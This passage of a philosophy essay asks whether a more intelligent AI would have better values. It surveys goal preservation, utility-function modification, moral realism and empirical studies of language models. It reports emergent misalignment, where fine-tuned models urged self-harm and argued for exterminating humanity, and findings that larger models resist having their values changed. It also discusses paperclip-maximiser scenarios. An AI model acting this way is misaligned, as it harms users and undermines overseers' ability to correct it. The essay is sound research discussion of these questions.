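| They can't reflect on their goals | False of a superintelligence, by definition |
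| They can, but wouldn't | They sometimes would, but nobody knows how often |
| They would reflect, but never revise their goals | True, or nearly true, outside some special cases |
| They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones | False, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

Häggström also thinks that the AlphaGo+++ example rests on a confusion between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. The machine could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe the claim about the moon, because it is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is also false that killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. Müller and Cannon could fairly object that "bad" doesn't mean that.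 Häggström accepts that his answer might fail if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could reflect on its ends. The argument for existential risk is compatible with this, because it requires only that such a machine might reflect and still keep a dangerous end. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But people also sometimes reflect and carry on as before, as the poisoner may have done after a week of wondering whether to go through with it.

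### Why an agent would keep its ends

Häggström's argument that a machine would rarely revise its goal comes from Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to ask whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Keeping its current goal would result in more, so it keeps it. Keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, so a machine can resist changing its goal without being stubborn or fearing change.

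The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. But one could say the same about anyone whose aims have changed. A man who has devoted himself to getting rich may stop seeing the point at fifty, but it seems wrong to say that his goal had always been to get rich until he found a worthier aim.

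Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also suggests that human flexibility may be a sign of confusion, in that people don't clearly know what their final ends are, if they have any, and so try one after another until something suits them. If he is right, the argument for preserving ends applies best to an agent with a single precise end, and much less to agents like us.

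Even an agent with a precise end sometimes has reason to give it up. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes several cases, most involving other agents who can at least partly see the agent's ends. In the simplest, a machine could make 50 paperclips with its own steel, or 100 with steel from a merchant whom it promises to pay afterwards. Paying her would cost it 20 paperclips. If it cares only about paperclips, it won't pay once it has the steel. She foresees this and refuses to supply any, so it makes 50. But if it first visibly alters itself to care a great deal about keeping its word, she supplies the steel, it pays her, and it ends up with 80.

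Bargaining and blackmail work in a similar way. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents would both get nothing. An agent that would hate to give in to blackmail makes a poor target. A paperclip maximiser that expects to make enemies might alter itself to detest green paperclips, so that its enemies will make lots of them out of spite. Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser ought to agree by its own standard.

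A few exceptions don't involve rivals. An agent might delete part of a complicated goal that no longer applies, to save memory. Or its goal might be partly about its own goals, as when someone bored by opera wants to come to love it.

Several changes of goal, each reasonable at the time, can lead to disaster by the standard of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser seal an alliance by both adopting a new goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks, giving in serves their shared goal, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips.

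These exceptions show that intelligence can influence an agent's ends, because a cleverer agent will notice more opportunities of this kind. But the agent doesn't discover in any of these cases that its old end wasn't worth pursuing. It gives up that end in exchange for a benefit, which it judges by the standard of the same end. Miller and colleagues accept that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change.

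### Reflection without a single answer

The argument for preserving ends also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its end is. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, mentions Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could build a true paperclip maximiser, because its search would lead it to borderline objects that it would count as paperclips and we wouldn't. Suppose a machine has to decide whether a clip too small to hold two sheets of paper together is a paperclip. It can't settle this by asking which answer would lead to more paperclips, because what counts as a paperclip depends on the answer.

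Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity, thinks that much of philosophy is working out how to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People start with judgements about familiar cases, propose a principle that fits them, test it on a new case, and adjust the principle or the judgements until the two fit. This can overturn something they used to accept. For example, a woman who has always eaten meat may decide that it is wrong. This kind of reflection can therefore criticise ends as well as find means to them.

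Carlsmith doubts that reasoning about values always has a single correct result. People may disagree about whether it is permissible to use pigs in medical experiments because they have different values. But even people who start from the same values might extend them differently, and there may be no fact about who did so correctly. They might still care very much that others extend those values their way, although they couldn't say exactly what their way is. Carlsmith therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. He thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar science and mathematics than on similar ethics, and even humans may not all converge on ethics.

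Carlsmith distinguishes being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. A superintelligence would know better than we do how we would extend our idea of honesty, but it might extend its own ideas differently. He thinks the disposition will be harder to produce than the ability. The disposition is also hard to test for, because philosophers, unlike forecasters, never get to see whether they were right.

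Carlsmith's main example of where this matters is manipulation. Most people agree that brainwashing is manipulative but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. Suppose an AI can predict that a man will call a tactic acceptable if it describes the tactic one way, and unacceptable if it describes it another way. The AI can't find out whether the tactic is manipulative simply by asking him, because its choice of description would determine his answer. It has to decide for itself how to extend the concept of manipulation to this case. Carlsmith thinks that many mistakes about borderline cases would do little lasting harm, but that systematic manipulation of people by AIs would be a catastrophe.

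Häggström reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that we picture an agent's final end as a point that may move as the agent reflects. If the point can settle almost anywhere, reflection can leave an agent with almost any end. If it can settle in only one place, every agent that reflects for long enough will arrive at the same end. If it can settle in a moderate number of places, where an agent finishes depends on where it starts and how it reflects. Carlsmith's view fits this third possibility. Reflection could then correct many of a person's ends, but Caligula, reflecting just as carefully, might still disagree with her.

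### Practices instead of final goals

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that rational people align their actions with practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, rather than acting from final goals. A practice includes actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, which sustain and develop one another. The essay's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best results build on earlier ones and lead to more good mathematics of many kinds. A mathematician who proves such a result performs a valuable act and helps increase the total amount of mathematics, but her proof is also part of mathematics, as a note is part of a melody.

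The essay sums up this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". The mathematician cares about the future of mathematics, but she promotes it by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors. Likewise, someone who cares about kindness tries to make the world kinder by kind means.

People also reflect on values differently if they don't divide them into means and ends. Suppose a man who values freedom learns that free people tend to be healthier and more comfortable. If he is looking for his final ends, he may conclude that freedom only seemed valuable in itself because it is so useful. The essay takes the same discovery as evidence that freedom is worth valuing for itself, because it belongs to a group of goods that support each other. Similarly, people who defend research in quantum physics often mention its applications without meaning that these are the only reason to do it. On this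 view, people can criticise an end by looking at how it affects the other things they value, and an end that undermines all of them would look suspect.

The essay also proposes a rule for weighing present kindness against future kindness. The agent scores an action's kindness, up to some limit, and adds a score for the kindness the action will lead to later, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 4, and a senior nurse has to correct a trainee who was rude to a patient.

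| What she could do | Kindness now | Later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk it over gently | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Speak a little sharply, so that he remembers | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Humiliate him in front of fifty colleagues, who all become kinder | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The nurse will speak a little sharply to someone, but she wouldn't humiliate him even if it made a thousand colleagues kinder. The essay grants that one could still describe such an agent as maximising something, though it would look unnatural. A defender of final ends could therefore say that the nurse does have a final end, and that it includes how she pursues it.

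The formula fits bad practices as well as good ones, whatever we call the nurse's aim. In a family feud, each generation takes revenge vengefully and leaves the next with more to avenge. The essay requires a practice to be able to sustain itself, but admits that some kinds of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves too. A reader commenting on Grietzer's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the newsletter version of the essay, objects that nobody knows which practices would come naturally to a machine, or whether they would resemble human virtues.

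The essay raises the case of an AI marriage therapist on Mars that might strip the Earth for computing power to help one couple. It answers that an agent needs general virtues, such as kindness, honesty and respect, which apply to everything it does. These would restrain the therapist, but it would have to acquire them separately, because it could be devoted to this couple's marriage without caring about anyone on Earth.

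## Whether a more intelligent agent would have better values

If the marriage therapist on Mars were far more intelligent than any human, it might work out for itself that stripping the Earth was wrong. But it would also have to care that it was wrong, and care enough to leave the Earth alone. People don't always manage all of this. A man may know that he ought to visit his aunt in hospital but not want to go, or he may want to go and still stay at home to watch the football.

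### The argument from moral realism

Dung discusses an argument, which Häggström set out in 2018, that a superintelligence would be moral because it would know what morality requires. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone's attitudes are (realism).
2. Agents can discover these truths, and more intelligent agents discover more truths of every kind. So a superintelligence would know what it morally ought to do.
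3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it (strong internalism).
4. So a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what it morally ought to do.

The case for the second step is that people who learn and reason well tend to know more about most subjects, and morality may be one of them. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special insight to see what was wrong with Hitler. And two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

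The third step also has a long history. Myers and Everett (2026) point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and that some modern philosophers hold that moral reasons move any rational agent who is aware of them. These views have some plausibility, since a woman who sees a toddler fall into a pond doesn't seem to need a separate wish to do the right thing before she wades in.

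Sceptics deny the second step. If Street's evolutionary argument works, people can't reliably know moral truths that are independent of their attitudes, and more intelligence wouldn't change that. Carlsmith's robot Rosie could become a thousand times more intelligent and still not know what was in the envelope. Externalists deny the third step.

The second and third steps are also hard to defend together. Intelligence would help most in discovering moral truths if naturalist realists are right, because a superintelligence could study what makes human lives go well as it would study anything else. But naturalists usually accept that someone could know all about what makes human lives go well and not care. If moral truths contain a built-in demand, as Mackie thought they would have to, it is easier to believe that knowing them would motivate an agent, but much harder to explain how anyone could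 discover them.

Even if all three premises are true, it follows only that the agent would have some motivation, so the therapist might slightly regret the loss of the Earth and still strip it.

### An unmoved superintelligence

Even granting strong internalism, Dung thinks the argument fails. On Dung's reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict what effects such judgements will have. In the same way, every champion has by definition won something, but it doesn't follow that a very fit athlete will win, only that she can't be called the champion if she loses.

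Internalism is compatible with a machine saying that killing is wrong and then turning everybody into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing is wrong, which is what strong internalists say about the amoralist. Dung calls this "not comforting".

The argument therefore seems to rely on two kinds of moral knowledge. Intelligence might well enable a machine to answer any moral question correctly, which is one way of knowing what it ought to do. But strong internalists hold that sincerely judging that you ought to do something also involves being moved to do it, and the second step gives no reason to expect that motivation in the machine. A defender could insist that a superintelligence surpasses us at everything, including sincere moral judgement. On that definition, the paperclip machine isn't a superintelligence, but it may be as good as one at engineering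 and persuasion, and so as dangerous.

A better reply is that some internalists are making a claim about reasons as well as words. They would say the machine has failed to grasp why killing is wrong, much as someone can list everything absurd about a joke without seeing that it is funny. If so, the machine has a cognitive defect, but they would still have to show that the defect makes it worse at anything else.

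People sometimes change what they care about after thinking about morality, which might suggest that a superintelligence would too. Dung replies that our final ends may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up by reasoning. This seems too narrow, since a woman can care about her children for their own sake, and she can come to care about other people's children. Dung also replies that people and AI systems are very different, and that an AI system's ends may come from a process that has little to do with its reasoning. This is more plausible, but whether it is true depends on how the system learns.

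### Railton on ethical learning

If designers added ethics to a finished intelligence, somebody could presumably take it out again and leave the rest intact. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that ethical sensitivity and general intelligence may instead have a common root, so that removing one would seriously damage the other. The argument draws on how children learn:

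1. An infant learns by forming expectations and correcting them. Nothing around her matters more than other people, so she has to learn what they want, believe and intend.
2. She predicts them better if she represents their aims and beliefs as theirs, and doesn't assume that they are the same as her own.
3. Ethical judgement uses the same abilities. It requires her to see how an action affects someone else, whether a person meant to do harm, and whom she can trust.
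4. She also learns most of what she knows from others, which works only if people are disposed to trust and help each other before they have proof that it will pay.
5. So the abilities and dispositions that make her intelligent also make her sensitive to ethics.

Children seem to acquire some ability to recognise value without much instruction. Railton cites studies in which toddlers spontaneously tried to help a stranger finish a task, with no promise of a reward, and in which three- and four-year-olds resisted an adult's rule because they thought it harmful or unfair. Railton also points to psychopaths, who often have trouble paying attention, controlling themselves and foreseeing what will go badly for them.

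Some informal evidence comes from Railton's students. About 75% of them say one shouldn't push the man off the footbridge to stop the trolley, a verdict Greene attributes to a learned aversion to pushing. Railton therefore asked about a case without pushing, in which one beckons to a man across the track and he steps in front of the trolley and dies. Between 60% and 70% still said one shouldn't do it. But 70% to 90% approved of waving five workers off the track even though a sixth, seeing the signal, would step onto it and be killed. The students also said they would trust a roommate less if they learned he had pushed or beckoned, but not if they learned he had waved.

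Railton concludes that they were judging what sort of person would do such a thing, using their everyday knowledge of people. If this is right, a machine that learned to predict people well might come to share many of our moral intuitions. Railton thinks it wouldn't need human feelings, because it could work out what others want and give their aims some weight for their own sake.

Giving weight to other people's aims means caring about them, however, and the first three steps of the argument don't show that a more intelligent agent would do so. A confidence trickster also has to know what his victims want and whom they trust, but he doesn't care about them. The fourth step is stronger. Railton accepts that clever manipulators can do well in a community of honest people, but argues that they couldn't build such a community, and that a community that shares what it learns will learn more. For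 example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive more safely than cars that used it to gain an advantage over each other.

But machines could cooperate with one another without caring about us, or cooperate with us only while it was useful. Railton expects superintelligent machines to see that people are worth more as partners than as "fodder", especially if the machines developed while working with us. Farmers worked with horses for centuries and had good reason to look after them, but most got rid of their horses once they could buy tractors.

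### Learning under any reward

Dung replies to Railton that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. The orthogonality thesis could be true even if a superintelligence had to be excellent at ethics. To undermine the thesis, one would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without having certain final ends.

Dung thinks current AI gives some reason to doubt that a more intelligent agent would have better values. In reinforcement learning, designers can choose almost any reward, and the program will get better at earning it as long as it receives the reward often enough to learn from. Some programs have become extremely good at collecting points in video games by doing something useless.

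But winning points in one game is a narrow skill. Dung leaves open whether designers could produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems no matter which reward they used. If they couldn't, broad competence would place some limits on an agent's ends. Taylor's Minecraft example suggests that such limits exist for beginners, though not that they favour good ends. Dung also doubts that the reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways, because their final ends are harder to identify.

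This matters for language models, which acquire much of their ability by learning to predict human writing. Developers then train them further to behave as helpful assistants. A model that is good at chemistry has also learned a great deal about promises, cruelty and how people treat their friends. Researchers can't easily produce a model that has learned chemistry without learning about these things too. But they can train a finished model to behave badly and test how this affects its other abilities.

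### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used this kind of further training to make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

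The purpose of the code seems to have mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or the same sort of insecure code presented as educational. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad advice, rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even examples that expressed odd aesthetic preferences.

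Domingues and colleagues wanted to know whether such models become worse in their values or merely worse at everything. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets, which gave them 104 retrained models, and tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, hostility to humanity and flattering agreement with the user. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour, they measured the change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

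shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, if a model deceives people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. The researchers also tested the models' scientific knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions, and recorded how often the models' answers made sense. The averages were as follows.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability scores (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
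|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift when they trained models on the same prompts with good answers, so the bad answers seem to have caused the shift. A model's susceptibility had no clear relation to its size. Qwen3.8-27B may have resisted only because its unusual design meant that the training method reached less of it than of the other models.

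These results count against a simple version of Railton's suggestion. Four of the models behaved considerably worse, while their ability scores changed by no more than two points. A defender of Railton could point to the coherence figures in the third column, because a model that stops making sense in an extra quarter of its answers has become less capable in some way. But Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence and its behaviour shifted only moderately, and Domingues and colleagues think the incoherence is probably a side effect of the extra training. Still, the ability scores come from a short arithmetic test, which measures little of the open-ended, cooperative problem-solving Railton has in mind.

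The experiment also damages the model's ethical behaviour only after the model has learned nearly everything it knows. EVR still understood right and wrong after an operation in his thirties, while the two patients injured as babies apparently never acquired that understanding. Similarly, a model might need to learn from people who care about each other to become intelligent, but then be able to behave badly without losing that intelligence.

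It is unclear how such training affects a model's moral knowledge. Domingues and colleagues list several possible explanations. In one, the model has already learned from human writing what a malicious character is like, and the training makes it act like one. Its knowledge of what people consider wrong would then remain intact, and it may be using that knowledge to choose its answers. Betley's discovery does suggest that a model's good and bad tendencies are connected with each other, though they seem less closely connected with its ability.

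### More coherent preferences

An agent that cares about things should show some pattern in what it chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two at a time, in both orders, and made it say which it preferred. They then tried to explain all its choices by giving every outcome an average worth, μ, and a variance, σ², since a model doesn't always answer the same way:

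probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If the parrot has an average worth of 1, a bicycle has an average worth of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The preferences of more capable models were also more similar to one another.

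Mazeika and colleagues think these models more likely agree because they learned from much the same text than because they are all discovering what is good, as a realist might hope. It would also be odd if some of the models' values were discoveries about what is good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

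Other researchers have questioned these results because *Utility Engineering* forced the models to choose. In the experiments reported in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), scores became much more even across countries when models could say that the lives of people from two countries were equally valuable. A hierarchy appeared when the experimenters removed this neutral option. A person forced to choose between two strangers' lives would also have to favour one, and it would be unfair to conclude that she thought that stranger's life was worth more.

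Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that each model has a single ranking of the options it chooses between. If a model had one ranking and departed from it only at random, then a model that chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. They tested seven models on sets of 50 items and found that nearly all broke this rule more than chance would explain. One model, deciding whom a runaway car should kill, chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself.

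Their rule assumes that every item's worth varies by the same amount. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows the worth of some outcomes to vary more than that of others, which can break the rule even if there is only one ranking. But it can't produce a circle like the one with the athlete. The models also broke the rule when they compared the populations of cities, so the inconsistency isn't limited to values.

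Averaging a model's answers can also hide inconsistency in how it ranks moral values. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a disloyal act or a physically cruel one. They used six groups of examples and presented each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 36 of the sets, but only eight if the model had to follow it at least 90% of the time. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the model's ranking or where that ranking broke down. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrong in one order and the second least bad in the other. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have neat and very similar moral rankings.

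This matters for the evidence test for a cognitive faculty, because the order in which two acts are described is not evidence about which is worse. People make such mistakes too. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first, so the models may do better when they can.

Even a consistent ranking may not show that a model cares. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models and, like Mazeika and colleagues, found coherent rankings. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports and translations for a competition, and said that if a model's entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. The judges, also language models, didn't know which outcome each entry was for. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time,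 about the rate expected by chance.

The models could have done better, since they produced the better piece 76.8% of the time when told how important it was to do well. When winning would have funded something harmful, their work beat work done for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. So a model may do worse work for a cause its developers have probably trained it to avoid, but its ranking of countries or animal species makes no detectable difference to what it does.

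### Moral judgement in current models

Larger language models agree more with people about morality. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with millions of human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The distance between a model's preferences and average human preferences was roughly proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large. This distance measures agreement with people rather than moral truth, so a model could score better without having better values. For example, it would score better if it came to share the participants' tendency to save people of higher social status.

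Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, studied whether models know which considerations matter. Philosophers had written lists of the points that a good analysis of various moral dilemmas should cover. When models discussed the dilemmas, they missed many of these points, and critics had concluded that they reason badly. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write such lists.

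| Models | Score for lists of considerations | Score for open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9% |
| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than critics had thought. The scores for the lists also differed little between models. One of the small models has only about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and is far less capable than the leading ones, yet its lists scored 81.2%. If models worked out which considerations matter through intelligence alone, the leading models should be far ahead. The models differed more in open discussion, which suggests that general ability helps more with organising these considerations than with knowing what they are.

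A model's moral knowledge most likely comes from human writing, in which people have argued about promises, cruelty and fairness for thousands of years. Good answers from a model are therefore weak evidence that intelligence discovers moral truths independently. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained only on texts by people who took slavery for granted came to object to slavery. Even then, it might have applied a principle from those texts more consistently than the writers did, and Street could say that this only extends the values it started with.

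Models that reach the same verdicts as people may give different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 cases. Three leading models agreed with the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. For some cases, the researchers also compared the principles that judges cited, dividing the number both judges cited by the number either cited. If one cites harm and dishonesty and the other harm and disrespect, the overlap is one third. For judgements about whether everyday acts were wrong, the average overlap was 0.35 between people and models, but only 0.42 between two people, so much of the difference is the ordinary variety in how people explain their judgements. The overlap among the leading models was much higher, at 0.69, as one might expect if they learned from similar text.

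Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a clearer difference between people and models. Both read about a doctor who either kept quiet about a colleague's fraudulent billing or reported it, and both thought better of the doctor who reported it. People didn't think that reporting showed a greater wish to help others, and they suspected more hostility towards the colleague. All five models rated the reporting doctor's wish to help higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and didn't consistently rate the doctor as more hostile. The models may be more charitable than people or more naive, and the story doesn't give enough information to tell which.

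All these tests measure what a model says about right and wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to identify and weigh moral considerations from the ability to act for moral reasons and take responsibility for what one does. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the answers of 13 models by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, whose highest stages involve appealing to general principles. The models nearly always gave reasons from the top two stages, which is unusual among adults, but even within the test, some used those reasons to justify choices typical of lower stages.

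### What people infer from intelligence

Many people seem to expect intelligent machines to be good. Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and were told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as extremely high or very low. The researchers defined intelligence for them as only the ability to achieve goals, whatever those were. Participants then separately rated the agent's grasp of morality, such as how well it understood moral norms, and its moral motivation, such as how much it wanted to help others and avoid harm.

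Participants thought that the more intelligent agents understood morality much better, which is reasonable. They also thought these agents were more motivated to be moral, although the description included nothing about what the agents wanted. In another study, participants rated an agent before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased its intelligence. The breakthrough made both Tom and OmegaAI seem more motivated to be moral, but the effect was nearly twice as large for OmegaAI.

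In one study, people trusted OmegaAI more after its intelligence increased but thought it no less dangerous, perhaps because a more capable agent can do more harm if it turns out badly.

These studies measure what people believe about machines, not whether those beliefs are right. Myers and Everett point out that the belief may be roughly accurate now, because developers work hard to make their most capable models behave well. But participants based their ratings on the agent's intelligence and knew nothing about how it was trained. If a company released a very capable model without that training, people who judged it by its intelligence would probably trust it just as much.
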